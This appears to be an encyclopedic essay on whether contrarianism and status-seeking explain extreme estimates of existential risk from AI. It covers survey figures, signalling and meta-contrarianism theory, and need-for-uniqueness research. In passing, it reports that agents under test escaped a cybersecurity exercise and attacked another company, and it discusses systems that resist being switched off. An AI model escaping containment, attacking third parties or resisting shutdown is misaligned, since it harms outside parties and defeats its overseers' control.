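# Contrarianism and status as explanations of extreme views about AI risk

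## What counts as an extreme view of AI risk, and what a motive explanation claims

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Estimates of this risk from researchers, company staff and the public span almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. People in the debate call a person's own estimate their "p(doom)". The high-risk view is that AI is likely or nearly certain to cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe, while the low-risk view is that the chance is zero or negligible.

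Both camps offer arguments about the technology, but they also explain each other's views, often by motive. Critics of the high-risk view suspect its holders of enjoying the feeling that they are among the few who see the truth. Critics of the low-risk view suspect its holders of wanting to look hard-headed or of protecting their standing in an industry. A motive explanation accounts for a belief by what it does for the person who holds it, and leaves aside the evidence. Even a correct account of why someone expects a catastrophe does not settle whether one is coming, because a belief held out of vanity can still be true.

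### The range of published estimates

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, and Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, are at opposite ends of the range. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gives Yampolskiy's estimate of existential risk from AI as 99% and LeCun's as effectively zero. LeCun rejects the scenario in which an AI system takes over, but he does not regard AI as harmless. *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), a report from TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington State, quotes him as naming "capture and centralized control of AI" as the biggest danger.

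Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, also belong at the upper end, though Yudkowsky declines to give a percentage. They wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Soares as calling extinction "the most likely outcome". In the same article, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that a scientific claim must be open to disproof. Her objection is not an estimate of zero. Some sceptics reject the probability scale itself, and it is a mistake to class them as holding the low-risk view.

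Most researchers give figures well inside these limits. The newest large survey of them is the fourth by AI Impacts, a research group whose *FAQ* on its method lists earlier rounds in 2016, 2022 and 2023. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 e-mail addresses of people who had published at six leading machine-learning venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a 10% response rate, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Respondents gave a probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three wordings of the question, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

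The mean exceeds the median because a minority gave very high answers. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania reproduces the quartiles of a December 2024 survey. He does not name it, but its date and median match those of the survey discussed above. A quarter of researchers answered 1% or less, and a quarter answered 25% or more. Half the researchers therefore fall between 1% and 25%, and both LeCun and Yampolskiy are outside that range.

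These figures are already old, since AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them only in September 2026. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a cybersecurity exercise and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which sharpened the public debate, according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited did not reply, and nobody knows whether they worry more or less than those who did. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list. A more recent but far smaller survey is consistent with these figures. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026, and more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe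 this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*.

### Extreme compared with whom

Whether an estimate is extreme depends on whose estimates it is compared with. Near-certainty of doom is not rare among Americans in general. 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, a Russian summary of a Politico poll from September 2026, reports that 17% of American respondents regarded the destruction of humanity by AI as almost certain. Another 20% saw a significant risk, 26% a moderate one and 15% a very small one, while 7% saw no threat. Very few machine-learning researchers think doom is almost certain, and about three-quarters of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey answered below 25%.

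Poll answers of this sort need caution because respondents can tick "almost certain" without consequence and without committing to a number. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults from October 2025 in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. In the same survey, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. The two answers are compatible, but many respondents may not feel the fear strongly.

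Forecasters' estimates are distributed differently again. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together subject experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Seven participants put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly zero. Among the rest, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%. By this group's standards, an estimate of 99% is extreme but one near zero is not.

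The rationalist community provides another standard for what counts as extreme. Its members gather around LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded in 2009 for discussing how to reason well, and they developed many of the arguments for high AI risk. The community overlaps with the professional field of AI safety. In February 2026, 59 leading figures in work on existential risk and AI safety answered a questionnaire, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. That estimate would fall in the top quarter among machine-learning researchers.

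People who attend an event on AI risk may give even higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard University, whose mean estimate before the event was 50.5%. It adapted its question from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, in which the median was 5%. The paper attributes the gap partly to self-selection, and partly to changes in the wording and two years of progress in AI between the surveys.

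The comparison also changes over time. Between the 2023 and 2024 rounds of the AI Impacts survey, the median rose from 5% to 10%, so a researcher whose estimate stayed at 10% went from above the median to matching it. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes the question of AI risk as having moved from the margins to the mainstream of scientific and policy debate.

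Critics who accuse someone of contrarianism or conformity need to specify whose opinion is supposed to matter to that person. A programmer who estimates AI risk at 90% disagrees with most of his profession but may agree with most of his friends. One critic could therefore accuse him of wanting to stand apart from his profession, and another of wanting to fit in with his friends.

### What the numbers measure

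Estimates differ partly because the questions differ. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, note that p(doom) typically refers to human extinction within the 21st century, whereas existential risk also includes futures in which people survive but remain locked in a drastically worse state. Time limits and conditions vary as well, and the figures in the next three sources are answers to five different questions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects the estimates of three researchers, Evan Hubinger, Geoffrey Irving and Marcus Williams. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* covers a survey by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, in which three mathematicians gave the highest answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgements of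 272 experts.

| Who | Estimate | Outcome | Time limit | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger (Anthropic) | over 10% | extinction | next decade | none stated |
| Irving (formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind) | about 50% | extinction | none stated | none stated |
| Williams (OpenAI) | reportedly 70% | extinction | three years | no regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Three mathematics professors at Chalmers, Gothenburg | 60–80% | extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control | before 2050 | none stated |
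| Panel of 272 experts | over 10%, for 18 of 24 risks | for example, over 1 million deaths or over $100 billion lost | 2025–2030 | business as usual |

The panel's outcome is far milder than extinction. A war or a pandemic can kill a million people without threatening the species, so a high figure from this panel is weak evidence about p(doom).

Similar opinions about AI risk can look far apart when they cover different time periods. If someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% per decade and expects it to stay constant, the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the 7.4 decades from 2026 to 2100 is 0.9 to the power 7.4, or about 46%, which leaves a 54% chance of catastrophe. The same person could therefore report their opinion as "10% within a decade" or "about even odds this century".

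Conditions can do the reverse and hide a disagreement behind a shared number. Growiec and Prettner separate p(doom) from p(doom|TAI), the probability of extinction given that transformative AI (TAI) arrives, by which they mean AI able to do every economically valuable task better than people. If catastrophe can come only through such AI, then

p(doom) = p(TAI) × p(doom|TAI).

Two people can have the same p(doom) and still disagree about the pace of the technology and how hard it is to control. One might give transformative AI a 30% chance of arriving this century and think that, if it does, it is 90% likely to kill everyone. Another might be sure that it will arrive and put the danger at 27%. Both have a p(doom) of 27%. Similarly, someone with a low p(doom) may expect safe superintelligence or no superintelligence at all. Yudkowsky and Soares make a conditional claim about what follows *if*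 someone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

Definitions also change as people repeat figures. On TVW, Aaron Scher of MIRI described the median view in the AI Impacts survey as "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all if we keep building it". The 10% figure was correct, but the survey question covered severe and permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and it did not include the condition that building continues.

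### Signals, status and contrarianism

Motive explanations borrow a few ideas from economics and social psychology. One is the signal, an action or stated opinion from which an audience infers a hidden quality, such as intelligence, courage or loyalty. The audience learns something from a signal only if people without the quality would find it harder to send or would lose more by sending it. Stating an opinion takes little effort, but it can damage a person's standing. An engineer who tells colleagues that their work may kill everyone risks ridicule, so they may infer that she has conviction. A safety researcher who tells worried colleagues that the danger is imaginary takes a similar risk, and they may infer something similar about him.

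A status motive is the wish for prestige, attention or respect from some audience. People can have this motive without being aware of it, so their denial is weak evidence against it and the accusation is easy to abuse. Status also depends on the audience, since a remark that raises a speaker's standing on LessWrong may lower it among the engineers at her office.

Contrarianism is a tendency to hold a view because most people, or most respected people, reject it. Many people hold minority opinions for ordinary reasons. A contrarian would lose interest in the view if the majority adopted it, unlike a dissenter who had been persuaded by the evidence.

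### Four forms of motive explanation

"They only believe it for status" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them may be worthless for another.

The strongest claim is that the motive created the belief. For example, a graduate student with no opinion about extinction from AI might join a laboratory where the senior staff laugh at the subject. She wants their respect, so she laughs along, and within a year she sincerely believes that the chance is zero. To support this explanation, a critic needs to know what she thought before she joined, which arguments she heard afterwards, and whether similar students in laboratories without this habit came to believe something else.

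A milder claim is that the belief began with evidence and the motive made it more extreme. Suppose a programmer reads the arguments carefully and arrives at 15%. His friends admire people who can face the worst, and over two years his estimate rises to 80% although he has learned nothing new. To test the claim, we could compare dated records of his estimates with the news and arguments that reached him over the same period. A jump in the week of the Hugging Face attack would suggest that he was responding to events, while a steady rise through quiet months, in step with his friends' approval, would suggest that their approval was influencing him.

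Sometimes the motive changes what a person says but not what they believe. A columnist might privately put the risk at 5% but tell his readers it is zero, because a hedged answer wins no applause. To show this, a critic would need to find a difference between his public and private opinions, in anonymous answers, letters or bets. People can also sound more moderate in public than they are. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, as saying that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express fear in private. This is one former employee's account of conversations that outsiders cannot check. If it is accurate, the pressure on those executives makes the range of opinion look narrower in public than it is.

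Finally, motives can affect who becomes visible. Imagine a conference of 200 researchers at which 198 put the risk between 1% and 40%, one puts it at zero and one at 98%. A television producer who wants a lively programme invites the last two. Neither guest has changed his mind or exaggerated, yet viewers conclude that the field is split into two camps. This is a selection effect, a pattern that arises from who enters a group. A critic can establish it only by comparing the visible people with a sample of everyone else.

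Palisade Research, a non-profit that warns about AI risk, has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. In one, Irving compares the odds of extinction to a coin toss, and in another, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts them at 10% or more. SMARTmania reports that Palisade concedes it approached people through its own contacts, that people with something to say were the most likely to agree, and that safety teams are over-represented. The interviews are therefore a poor guide to what a typical employee of these companies thinks, but they are still good evidence of what Irving and Nanda think. How Palisade found the two men has no bearing on how either reached his estimate.

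## Meta-contrarianism: rejecting the clever opinion to stand above it

If enough clever people reject a popular opinion, rejecting it no longer sets them apart, and someone who wants to stand out from them can return to something like the original opinion. Scott Alexander named this move meta-contrarianism in his LessWrong essay *Intellectual Hipsters and Meta-Contrarianism* (2010). Critics can use the idea against either extreme of opinion on AI risk, which makes it attractive in argument and hard to test.

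### How a clever opinion becomes a signal

Alexander starts by observing that people who have recently become rich buy showy things so that nobody will take them for poor. Families who have been rich for generations are unlikely to be mistaken for poor and don't want to look newly rich, so they dress plainly and end up looking rather like people with less money. Economists call this countersignalling, which means showing high quality by not sending the signal that people of middling quality send.

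He then applies the idea to opinions, using death as his example. Any five-year-old can explain why death is bad. Noticing its benefits, such as making room for a new generation, takes more thought because they are so small compared with the harm, so mentioning them suggests intelligence. Other people copy the remark, and some exaggerate it until death sounds like a good thing. Alexander's hypothesis is that when one side of a question has obvious arguments and the other relies on arguments most people would miss, holding the less obvious opinion becomes a signal of intelligence, even if that opinion is wrong. He limits this to questions whose answers are unclear or hard to establish, since nobody looks clever by claiming that 1 + 1 = 3, and the long-term danger of AI meets that condition.

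Once moderately clever people all praise the benefits of death, repeating the point no longer impresses anyone. A person who wants to stand above them can say that death is simply bad. Alexander thinks this meta-contrarian happens to be right, but that the same move leads to the wrong conclusion about global warming. A naive person sees only good in industrial production, and a better-informed one sees that it heats the planet. Someone keen not to sound like the better-informed person then decides that the warming is exaggerated or natural.

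Alexander writes these sequences as triads of a simple opinion, a clever opinion that corrects it, and a meta-contrarian opinion that rejects the correction. One example is "don't care about Africa / give aid to Africa / don't give aid to Africa". The first and third opinions both lead to giving nothing, but for different reasons, and meta-contrarians take care to keep the difference visible. One commenter on the essay observed that hipsters who scorn expensive jeans do not go back to Wal-Mart but look for unusual clothes in thrift shops, where people indifferent to fashion would not bother to search.

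His evidence that status drives any of this is thin. He points out that people get deep satisfaction from arguing for these positions even when their arguments are unlikely to change policy, and that they take disagreement personally. But people also enjoy defending opinions they have good reasons to hold, and an argument about whether everyone will die can easily become personal. He asks readers who notice the tendency in themselves to be more suspicious of a belief that contradicts the prevailing clever opinion, especially if they enjoy holding it. He does not ask them to drop their opinions, since that would only be another attempt to stand above the others.

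Wanting credit can also give people a reason to be right. In a later post, *Contra Kriss On Nerds And Hipsters*, Alexander describes hipsters as people who build an identity on finding good things before anyone else, and distinguishes them from people who merely copy the pose. Someone who worried about AI early and wanted credit for discovering the problem would get it only if others eventually agreed that the worry was sound.

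Two footnotes in the 2010 essay limit its use for attacking other people's views. In one, Alexander warns that an opinion's place in a triad is no evidence of whether it is true. He agrees with the simple and meta-contrarian opinions about death and with the clever opinion about warming, and he remarks that otherwise we could use human psychology to find out whether the planet is warming. In the other, he suggests that contrarians may go on feeling contrarian after their view has become the norm, though he admits that his only evidence is introspection. If he is right, feeling part of a brave minority is weak evidence of being in one. A programmer who began to worry about AI in 2009 may still feel like a rebel in 2026, in an office where everyone shares the worry.

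People can return to the simple opinion for reasons unrelated to status, and another commenter offered a statistical explanation. It assumes that the simple and clever opinions are both rough guesses, each as likely to be too high as too low, and that better-informed people later find the truth. Half the time, the two guesses err in opposite directions, so the truth lies between them and anyone who corrects the clever guess moves towards the simple one. The other half of the time, they err in the same direction. If they are equally accurate on average, the simple guess is nearer the truth in half of these cases, and the correction again moves towards it. Three in four corrections therefore look like meta-contrarianism even if nobody is seeking status. If the simple guess is usually less accurate than the clever one, the share falls but stays above one half. A further commenter doubted that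 uninformed opinions are as likely to be too high as too low, and they may well not be on a subject that many people know from films.

### Who can afford the simple opinion

Alexander's analogy has a formal counterpart in economics. In *Too cool for school?*, Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002) asked why good students are often embarrassed to answer a teacher's easy questions while mediocre students are eager to. In the standard theory of signalling, better people send stronger signals, and silence looks like weakness. The three economists changed one assumption by giving the audience some imperfect information about each person besides the signal. Each person has to decide whether to signal without knowing what the audience has learned. The economist Robin Hanson posted the abstract of an early version to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology.

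Suppose, for example, that speakers of low, medium and high ability are worth 0, 4 and 10 to an audience, and that the audience gives each speaker as much esteem as it thinks he is worth. A speaker can signal his ability by stating the clever opinion and defending it. For a low type, this is as bad as losing 5 units of esteem, because he has to prepare hard and may still stumble. For a medium type it is as bad as losing 1, and for a high type it is no burden. The audience also forms an impression of each speaker from his past work and conversation. A low type never makes a good impression, a medium type makes one with probability 0.2, and a high type always does.

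Suppose the audience expects only medium types to signal. It then assigns a value of 4 to anyone who signals. It assigns a speaker who does not signal a value of 10 if he makes a good impression and 0 if he makes a bad one.

| Type | Payoff from signalling | Payoff from not signalling | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 − 5 = −1 | 0 | do not signal |
| Medium | 4 − 1 = 3 | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2 | signal |
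| High | 4 − 0 = 4 | 10 | do not signal |

The pattern is stable because no type gains by switching and each behaves as the audience expects. The high type could easily send the signal but doesn't, because it would make him look like a medium type.

Now suppose that the impression carries no information and that there are as many low types as high types. The audience can't tell low types from high types if neither signals, so it values anyone who doesn't signal at 5, the average of 0 and 10. A medium type gets 3 by signalling and 5 by not signalling, so he stops, and it is no longer true that only medium types signal. High types can safely avoid signalling only if the audience already has some way of recognising them.

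So only people whom others already think clever can safely give the simple opinion. In the original example, a medium type with probability *p* of making a good impression expects 10*p* if he does not signal and 3 if he does, so he can drop the clever opinion once *p* exceeds 0.3. A celebrated professor can say "the machines might just kill us", or "we can just switch it off", in those words. A first-year student who says either may sound as if she has never read anything on the subject, so she uses technical vocabulary. But eminent people also have less to lose by saying what they think, and would probably speak more bluntly than students even if they had no wish to stand above anyone.

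The example also reveals a gap in Alexander's account, because he treats the clever opinion as easy to copy. Low types in the example keep quiet because the signal costs them 5. If they could learn to recite the opinion at a cost below 4, they would gain, and the audience could no longer infer medium ability from it. Slogans about alignment or hype are very easy to repeat, so the model fits only where holding the clever opinion means defending it against questions that a bluffer could not answer. Alexander's warning about truth also holds in the model, because esteem depends entirely on the speaker's presumed ability and not on whether the opinion is true.

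Feltovich and colleagues also show that the pattern depends on a reliable reputation. In their example, low, medium and high types of job applicants, with productivities of 400, 700 and 900, decide whether to mention good school grades, and the employer also receives a recommendation from a former boss. If the recommendation always separates low from high types, high types gain 200 by not mentioning their grades. If a quarter of low types get good recommendations and a quarter of high types get bad ones, the gain shrinks to 12.5.

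The economists tested their theory at the University of Pittsburgh in 1995, mostly on undergraduates. In each round, every student drew an ability level and chose a good or a bad grade, and a computer playing the employers set wages. High types received a small bonus for a good grade, so they had to give up money to countersignal. When the extra information was useful, 1 high type in 16 chose a bad grade in the first round and 9 in 16 did in the last. When it was worthless, only 1 in 12 did in the last round. People can therefore learn to countersignal, though slowly and unevenly. However, the difference between high and medium types in that last round was not statistically significant, and because the employers were simulated, the experiment could not show whether human audiences recognise countersignalling.

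Under the same conditions, the theory can also allow a stable pattern in which high types signal, another in which they do not, and mixtures of the two. If there is a still higher type, its members may signal to distinguish themselves from the countersignallers. A critic can therefore call an eminent person's opinion countersignalling if it is simple and signalling if it is complicated.

### Two triads for AI risk

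One triad for AI risk runs "robots will kill us / that is science fiction / they really might". A dispute about the *Terminator* films, in which a military computer system called Skynet sets out to exterminate humanity, roughly follows this pattern. In a 2021 podcast, the columnist Matthew Yglesias asked the journalist Kelsey Piper whether the danger in the films was real, and she replied that AI risk did not look much like *Terminator*. The pseudonymous blogger skluug (2022) objected to such answers in *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*, pointing out that Skynet attacks people because it sees them as a threat and they try to switch it off, not because it has any special hatred of them. This is close to what many researchers fear. In skluug's view, people who warn about AI disown the film largely because they do not want to sound crazy. In *The case for Terminator analogies*,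 Yglesias similarly calls the film a good way to frame a discussion of AI risk.

The dispute fits the triad only in part. Piper was separating a sophisticated worry from a crude one, whereas the clever opinion in the triad dismisses the worry altogether. The countersignalling model also fits Yglesias better than skluug, though both defended the film. Yglesias is an established columnist, so he can praise an action film without making readers doubt his intelligence. skluug claims "zero relevant expertise" and, according to the model, should have preferred technical language. A defender of the model could answer that skluug's detailed knowledge of the films and the research itself impressed readers. That may be correct, but it is an after-the-fact explanation and does not show what motivated either writer.

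The other triad is "AI is just a tool / it will kill us / that is a nerd's fantasy". The simple opinion comes from everyday use of software that mostly does what people ask. The clever opinion depends on arguments that a capable system might pursue goals nobody intended. The meta-contrarian knows those arguments and finds them faintly embarrassing. *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (2026), a statistics blog post by West Coast Stat Views, is close to this third position. It treats "AI doomsters" as an outgrowth of techno-optimism and calls their quarrel with the optimists "essentially a sectarian disagreement", so a reader who accepts this can look down on both groups.

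An engineer who says that extinction by AI is a fantasy holds the clever opinion in the *Terminator* triad, where she looks down on people who take films seriously. In the tool triad she is the meta-contrarian and looks down on people who take LessWrong seriously. Her colleague who puts the risk at 95% is the meta-contrarian in the *Terminator* triad but merely clever in the tool triad. Together, the triads form the sequence "just a tool / it will kill us / a nerd's fantasy / they really might", and either side can add another step. Each can accuse the other of showing off, and no opinion about AI would be evidence against the accusation. The theory of meta-contrarianism predicts nothing here until the critic specifies which opinion is simple, which is clever, and who sees them that way, before checking who believes what.

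### Fixing the levels in advance

Asking people who have not studied the question does not clearly identify the simple opinion. In the Politico poll, more Americans thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity than saw no threat, which favours the *Terminator* triad. Yet most chatbot users in the YouGov survey found chatbots at least somewhat helpful, and for them "just a tool" is an equally natural place to start. A poll question about the end of humanity may remind people of the film, while one about writing e-mails will make them think of a tool. Commenters on Alexander's essay had the same trouble with politics. One argued that small children want free medicine for the poor, so left-wing opinions are the simple ones and conservatism is contrarian. Someone conceded in reply that what seems natural depends on a person's age and social setting.

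Alexander's own criterion is how subtle the supporting points are. A researcher could measure this by giving beginners ten minutes to list reasons for and against expecting AI to cause extinction, then counting how many of them think of each reason. The clever opinion would be the one whose reasons few beginners find. But both opinions probably have easy and difficult defences. skluug reduces the case for worry to the claims that AI may become more powerful than people and may not share our goals, which many beginners would think of unaided. It takes longer to explain why a system with a harmless goal might still resist being switched off. On the other side, "unplug it" occurs to everyone, but a good argument that the system would let us do so is much harder to produce. If subtlety belongs to arguments rather than conclusions, critics need to sort people into levels by the reasons they give,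 because they can't do it from p(doom) alone.

A person's history establishes the order of their opinions more reliably. One man feared Skynet at twelve, learned at university to laugh at it and began to worry again at thirty, so he passed through the *Terminator* triad. His colleague used machine learning as a tool for years, read LessWrong, became frightened and later decided that the arguments were overblown, so she passed through the tool triad. Old posts and e-mails could confirm the order in each case. This makes the theory testable for individuals, but it means giving up claims about a whole camp. Confirming the order also would not rule out ordinary learning, since people who correct an overshoot often move back towards their first opinion for the statistical reason given above.

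Whom a person ridicules might show whom he wants to stand above. Alexander notes that people at each level put energy into insulting those at other levels, so readers who do not know an author could record whom he mocks in a sample of his posts. A meta-contrarian should mostly mock people with the clever opinion. This test can mislead because people mock the opponents they meet. A sceptic on a forum full of worried programmers will mock them whether he wants status or simply thinks they are wrong.

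The countersignalling model suggests a U-shaped curve, with the simple opinion common among the least and most esteemed people and the clever opinion common in between. Existing surveys seem to fit this curve, with fear as the simple opinion, if AI safety leaders rank above machine-learning researchers in esteem. Many Americans are frightened, machine-learning researchers typically give modest estimates of the risk, and leading figures in AI safety typically give higher ones. But the two camps dispute that ranking, and the surveys asked different questions. Ranking people by scientific citations or forecasting record could produce a different curve.

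The most promising way to test the theory is to fix the levels inside one organisation at one time. Suppose that most junior researchers in a laboratory dismiss extinction with technical arguments, while its office staff worry about it because of films. The theory then predicts that some of the laboratory's most admired researchers will say plainly that AI might kill everyone, and that researchers of middling reputation will rarely do so. In an AI safety organisation where junior staff recite arguments for doom and new arrivals think of AI as a tool, the most admired people should be the ones who are unworried about extinction. If the most admired people in both places share the majority opinion, the theory fails in both. If they dissent as predicted, a critic still has to rule out that they know more, or that seniority has made it safer for them to speak candidly.

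### Why people discount dissenters

Status may also explain why people refuse to adopt unusual opinions. In *The Contrarian Status Catch-22* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines a correct idea that sounds strange. Its first supporters care little about conformity, so they tend to hold other odd opinions too, and they state the idea without the deference that high-status opponents expect. More cautious people don't want to be associated with arrogant eccentrics, so they stay away, which leaves the idea with its eccentric supporters.

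Yudkowsky's example is the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which holds that every possible outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch of reality. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had told him that he was less uncomfortable with the interpretation itself than with "the air of satisfaction that often comes with it". Yudkowsky took this as a clue that people resist the idea because of who believes it, though he acknowledges that Aaronson had not conceded the argument. In *Why Many-Worlds is not like Copernicanism*, Aaronson grants that many-worlds is the straightforward reading of the theory, but he finds the step from present experiments to the reality of many worlds "brittle". This is an argument about physics, and explaining his social discomfort does not answer it.

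The post's more useful evidence is Yudkowsky's observation that atheists hear "but we don't know everything about the universe" more often than priests do. Someone who objected to overconfidence itself would say it to both. Similarly, a critic of overconfidence about AI risk should object as strongly to an estimate of exactly zero as to one of 99%. Unequal treatment suggests that the critic is reacting to how respectable the opinion is, unless he can show that the evidence favours one end.

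If Yudkowsky is right, dissenters meet disdain whether or not their opinion is correct, so the disdain is weak evidence about whether it is. This applies equally to someone who warned of extinction in 2009 and to someone who now puts the risk at zero in an office full of alarmed colleagues. The disdain need not last, since concern about AI has spread well beyond its first supporters. One possible test of those supporters' motives is whether they keep their opinion as it becomes respectable.

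The mechanism gives dissenters no reason for confidence, because cranks meet the same disdain. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that smug contrarians usually hold many contrarian beliefs, and suspected that these beliefs are not accurate enough on average to justify the smugness. The commenter thought that such people probably also want to defy the existing status order, so both sides may be acting on status. Yudkowsky's mechanism and this objection both depend on the assumption that people with a taste for dissent show it across unrelated subjects. Psychologists have tried to measure a similar personality trait, which they call need for uniqueness.

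## The contrarian personality and what has been measured

LessWrong's *Contrarianism* page defines a contrarian as anyone who holds a position against the majority. That definition covers three tendencies that psychologists separate. Need for uniqueness is how strongly a person wants to differ from others. Reactance is the urge to resist when others seem to restrict one's freedom, for example by saying what to think. Independent judgement means deciding on the evidence, whether or not the result is popular.

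Suppose a company asks all its staff to sign a statement that AI is the greatest danger facing humanity. An engineer with a strong need for uniqueness refuses because everyone else is signing, and would like the statement better if only three colleagues supported it. A reactant accountant objects to being asked, though he might have signed the same text if he had found it himself. An independent lawyer reads it, finds the argument weak and declines. The refusals look alike, but only the engineer and the accountant have a motive to disagree regardless of the argument. If the company had asked staff to declare the danger imaginary, the same motives would have pushed those two towards the high-risk view.

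The LessWrong post *Narcissistic Contrarianism* shows how easily critics confuse sincere dissenters with people who want to stand out. It describes a type of thinker who collects startling opinions for their own sake and uses them to impress an audience. One commenter objected that the post gave no way to tell such a person from a sincere dissenter, and joked that people call themselves original thinkers but call others with the same habits narcissistic contrarians. Another suggested that some people follow each criticism of a theory until they find no further objection. They can end up with a mixture of opinions that no group shares, without wanting to stand out.

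### Measuring the wish to differ

Researchers usually measure need for uniqueness with self-report questionnaires. One common scale has four statements, such as "I prefer being different from other people", which respondents rate from "not at all" to "extremely". In *I Know Things They Don't Know!*, Lantian and colleagues (2017) gave 208 American participants both this scale and an older one with 32 statements. The three parts of the older scale measure lack of concern about other people's reactions, desire not to always follow rules, and willingness to defend one's beliefs in public. Someone who judges independently could score high on the first and third parts without wanting to be different from other people.

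Lantian and colleagues compared each part with belief in conspiracy theories. After correcting for the number of tests, they found a statistically significant link only with the desire not to follow rules. The correlation was .22, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. This hints that conspiracy believers dislike rules more than they disregard other people's opinions. But the analysis was exploratory, and a dislike of rules could reflect reactance as easily as a wish to be unique.

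### Do people believe conspiracy theories in order to be different?

Researchers have tested the idea that people adopt beliefs to feel special mainly on conspiracy theories, because these offer knowledge that most people lack. Among 190 French participants, Lantian and colleagues found that stronger believers in conspiracy theories were more likely to think that their information was hidden from the public (r = .46). In an American sample, need for uniqueness itself had a correlation of only .17 with conspiracy belief. When the researchers pooled their results with those of a similar project by two German psychologists, the correlation was .20. Squared, this means that the trait statistically accounts for 4% of the variation in belief.

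They also checked whether people might feel unique by strongly *rejecting* conspiracy theories. If so, need for uniqueness would be higher among firm believers and firm sceptics than among people in between, but they found no significant evidence of this pattern. The same check would be useful for studying AI risk, because someone who wants to differ from moderate colleagues could give an estimate of either 0% or 99%.

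A correlation can't establish that wanting to be different causes people to believe conspiracy theories. People who already believe one may, for example, come to think of themselves as unusual. Lantian and colleagues therefore tried to change need for uniqueness directly, by asking French psychology students to write about the importance of either individuality or conformity. The students then read an invented news report about a bus crash in Moldova that killed eight opposition politicians. On a 9-point scale of belief that the crash was a plot, the 67 students who had written about individuality averaged 4.97, and the 76 who had written about conformity averaged 4.52. In a second experiment, 375 people read that success in life comes either from trying to be different or from trying to be similar. The first group averaged 5.32 and the second 4.97.

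Neither difference was statistically significant by the usual standard (p = .078 and p = .081), but the pooled difference was. It was about a fifth of a standard deviation, so a random person from the "different" groups would have had roughly a 56% chance of believing more strongly than a random person from the "similar" groups. In the second experiment, however, the two groups reported almost the same need for uniqueness after reading the text. The researchers suggest that people may have felt awkward admitting to this need after reading that it was advantageous. Or the text may have changed something other than their need for uniqueness.

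The German project provides a more direct test of contrarianism, because it varied how popular a theory seemed. Earlier research had suggested that people with a high need for uniqueness resist majority views and are more open to minority ones. Imhoff and Lamberty (2017), in *Too special to be duped*, tested this with an invented theory. As Oxenham (2017) describes in *Believing widely doubted conspiracy theories satisfies some people's need to feel special*, they told 290 American participants that smoke detectors produce dangerous sound waves. They told half the participants that 81% of Germans believed this, and the other half that 81% doubted it.

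The theory's popularity made no difference to participants as a whole, but those who tended to believe in conspiracies found it more convincing when it seemed to be a minority opinion. After the researchers revealed that they had made the theory up, a quarter of the sample still believed it, and those with a higher need for uniqueness were more likely to do so. Imhoff and Lamberty claim only that the desire to stick out from the crowd plays "a small part". Their experiment also allows an explanation without vanity. People who think that the powerful hide the truth should expect a true theory to have few supporters, so hearing that most Germans doubt it gives them little reason to reject it.

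Later experiments have been less favourable. Altgilbers (2025), in *Clarifying the Role of Need for Uniqueness in Preferences for Conspiratorial Beliefs*, again found the correlation, but telling people how unique they were did not by itself change their conspiracy beliefs in either of two experiments. The effect of telling them depended on how they preferred to think. A thesis on 217 Texan students, *Does fulfilling a need for uniqueness decrease conspiracy theory endorsement?*, found no effect from false feedback about uniqueness, though the students may not have believed the feedback.

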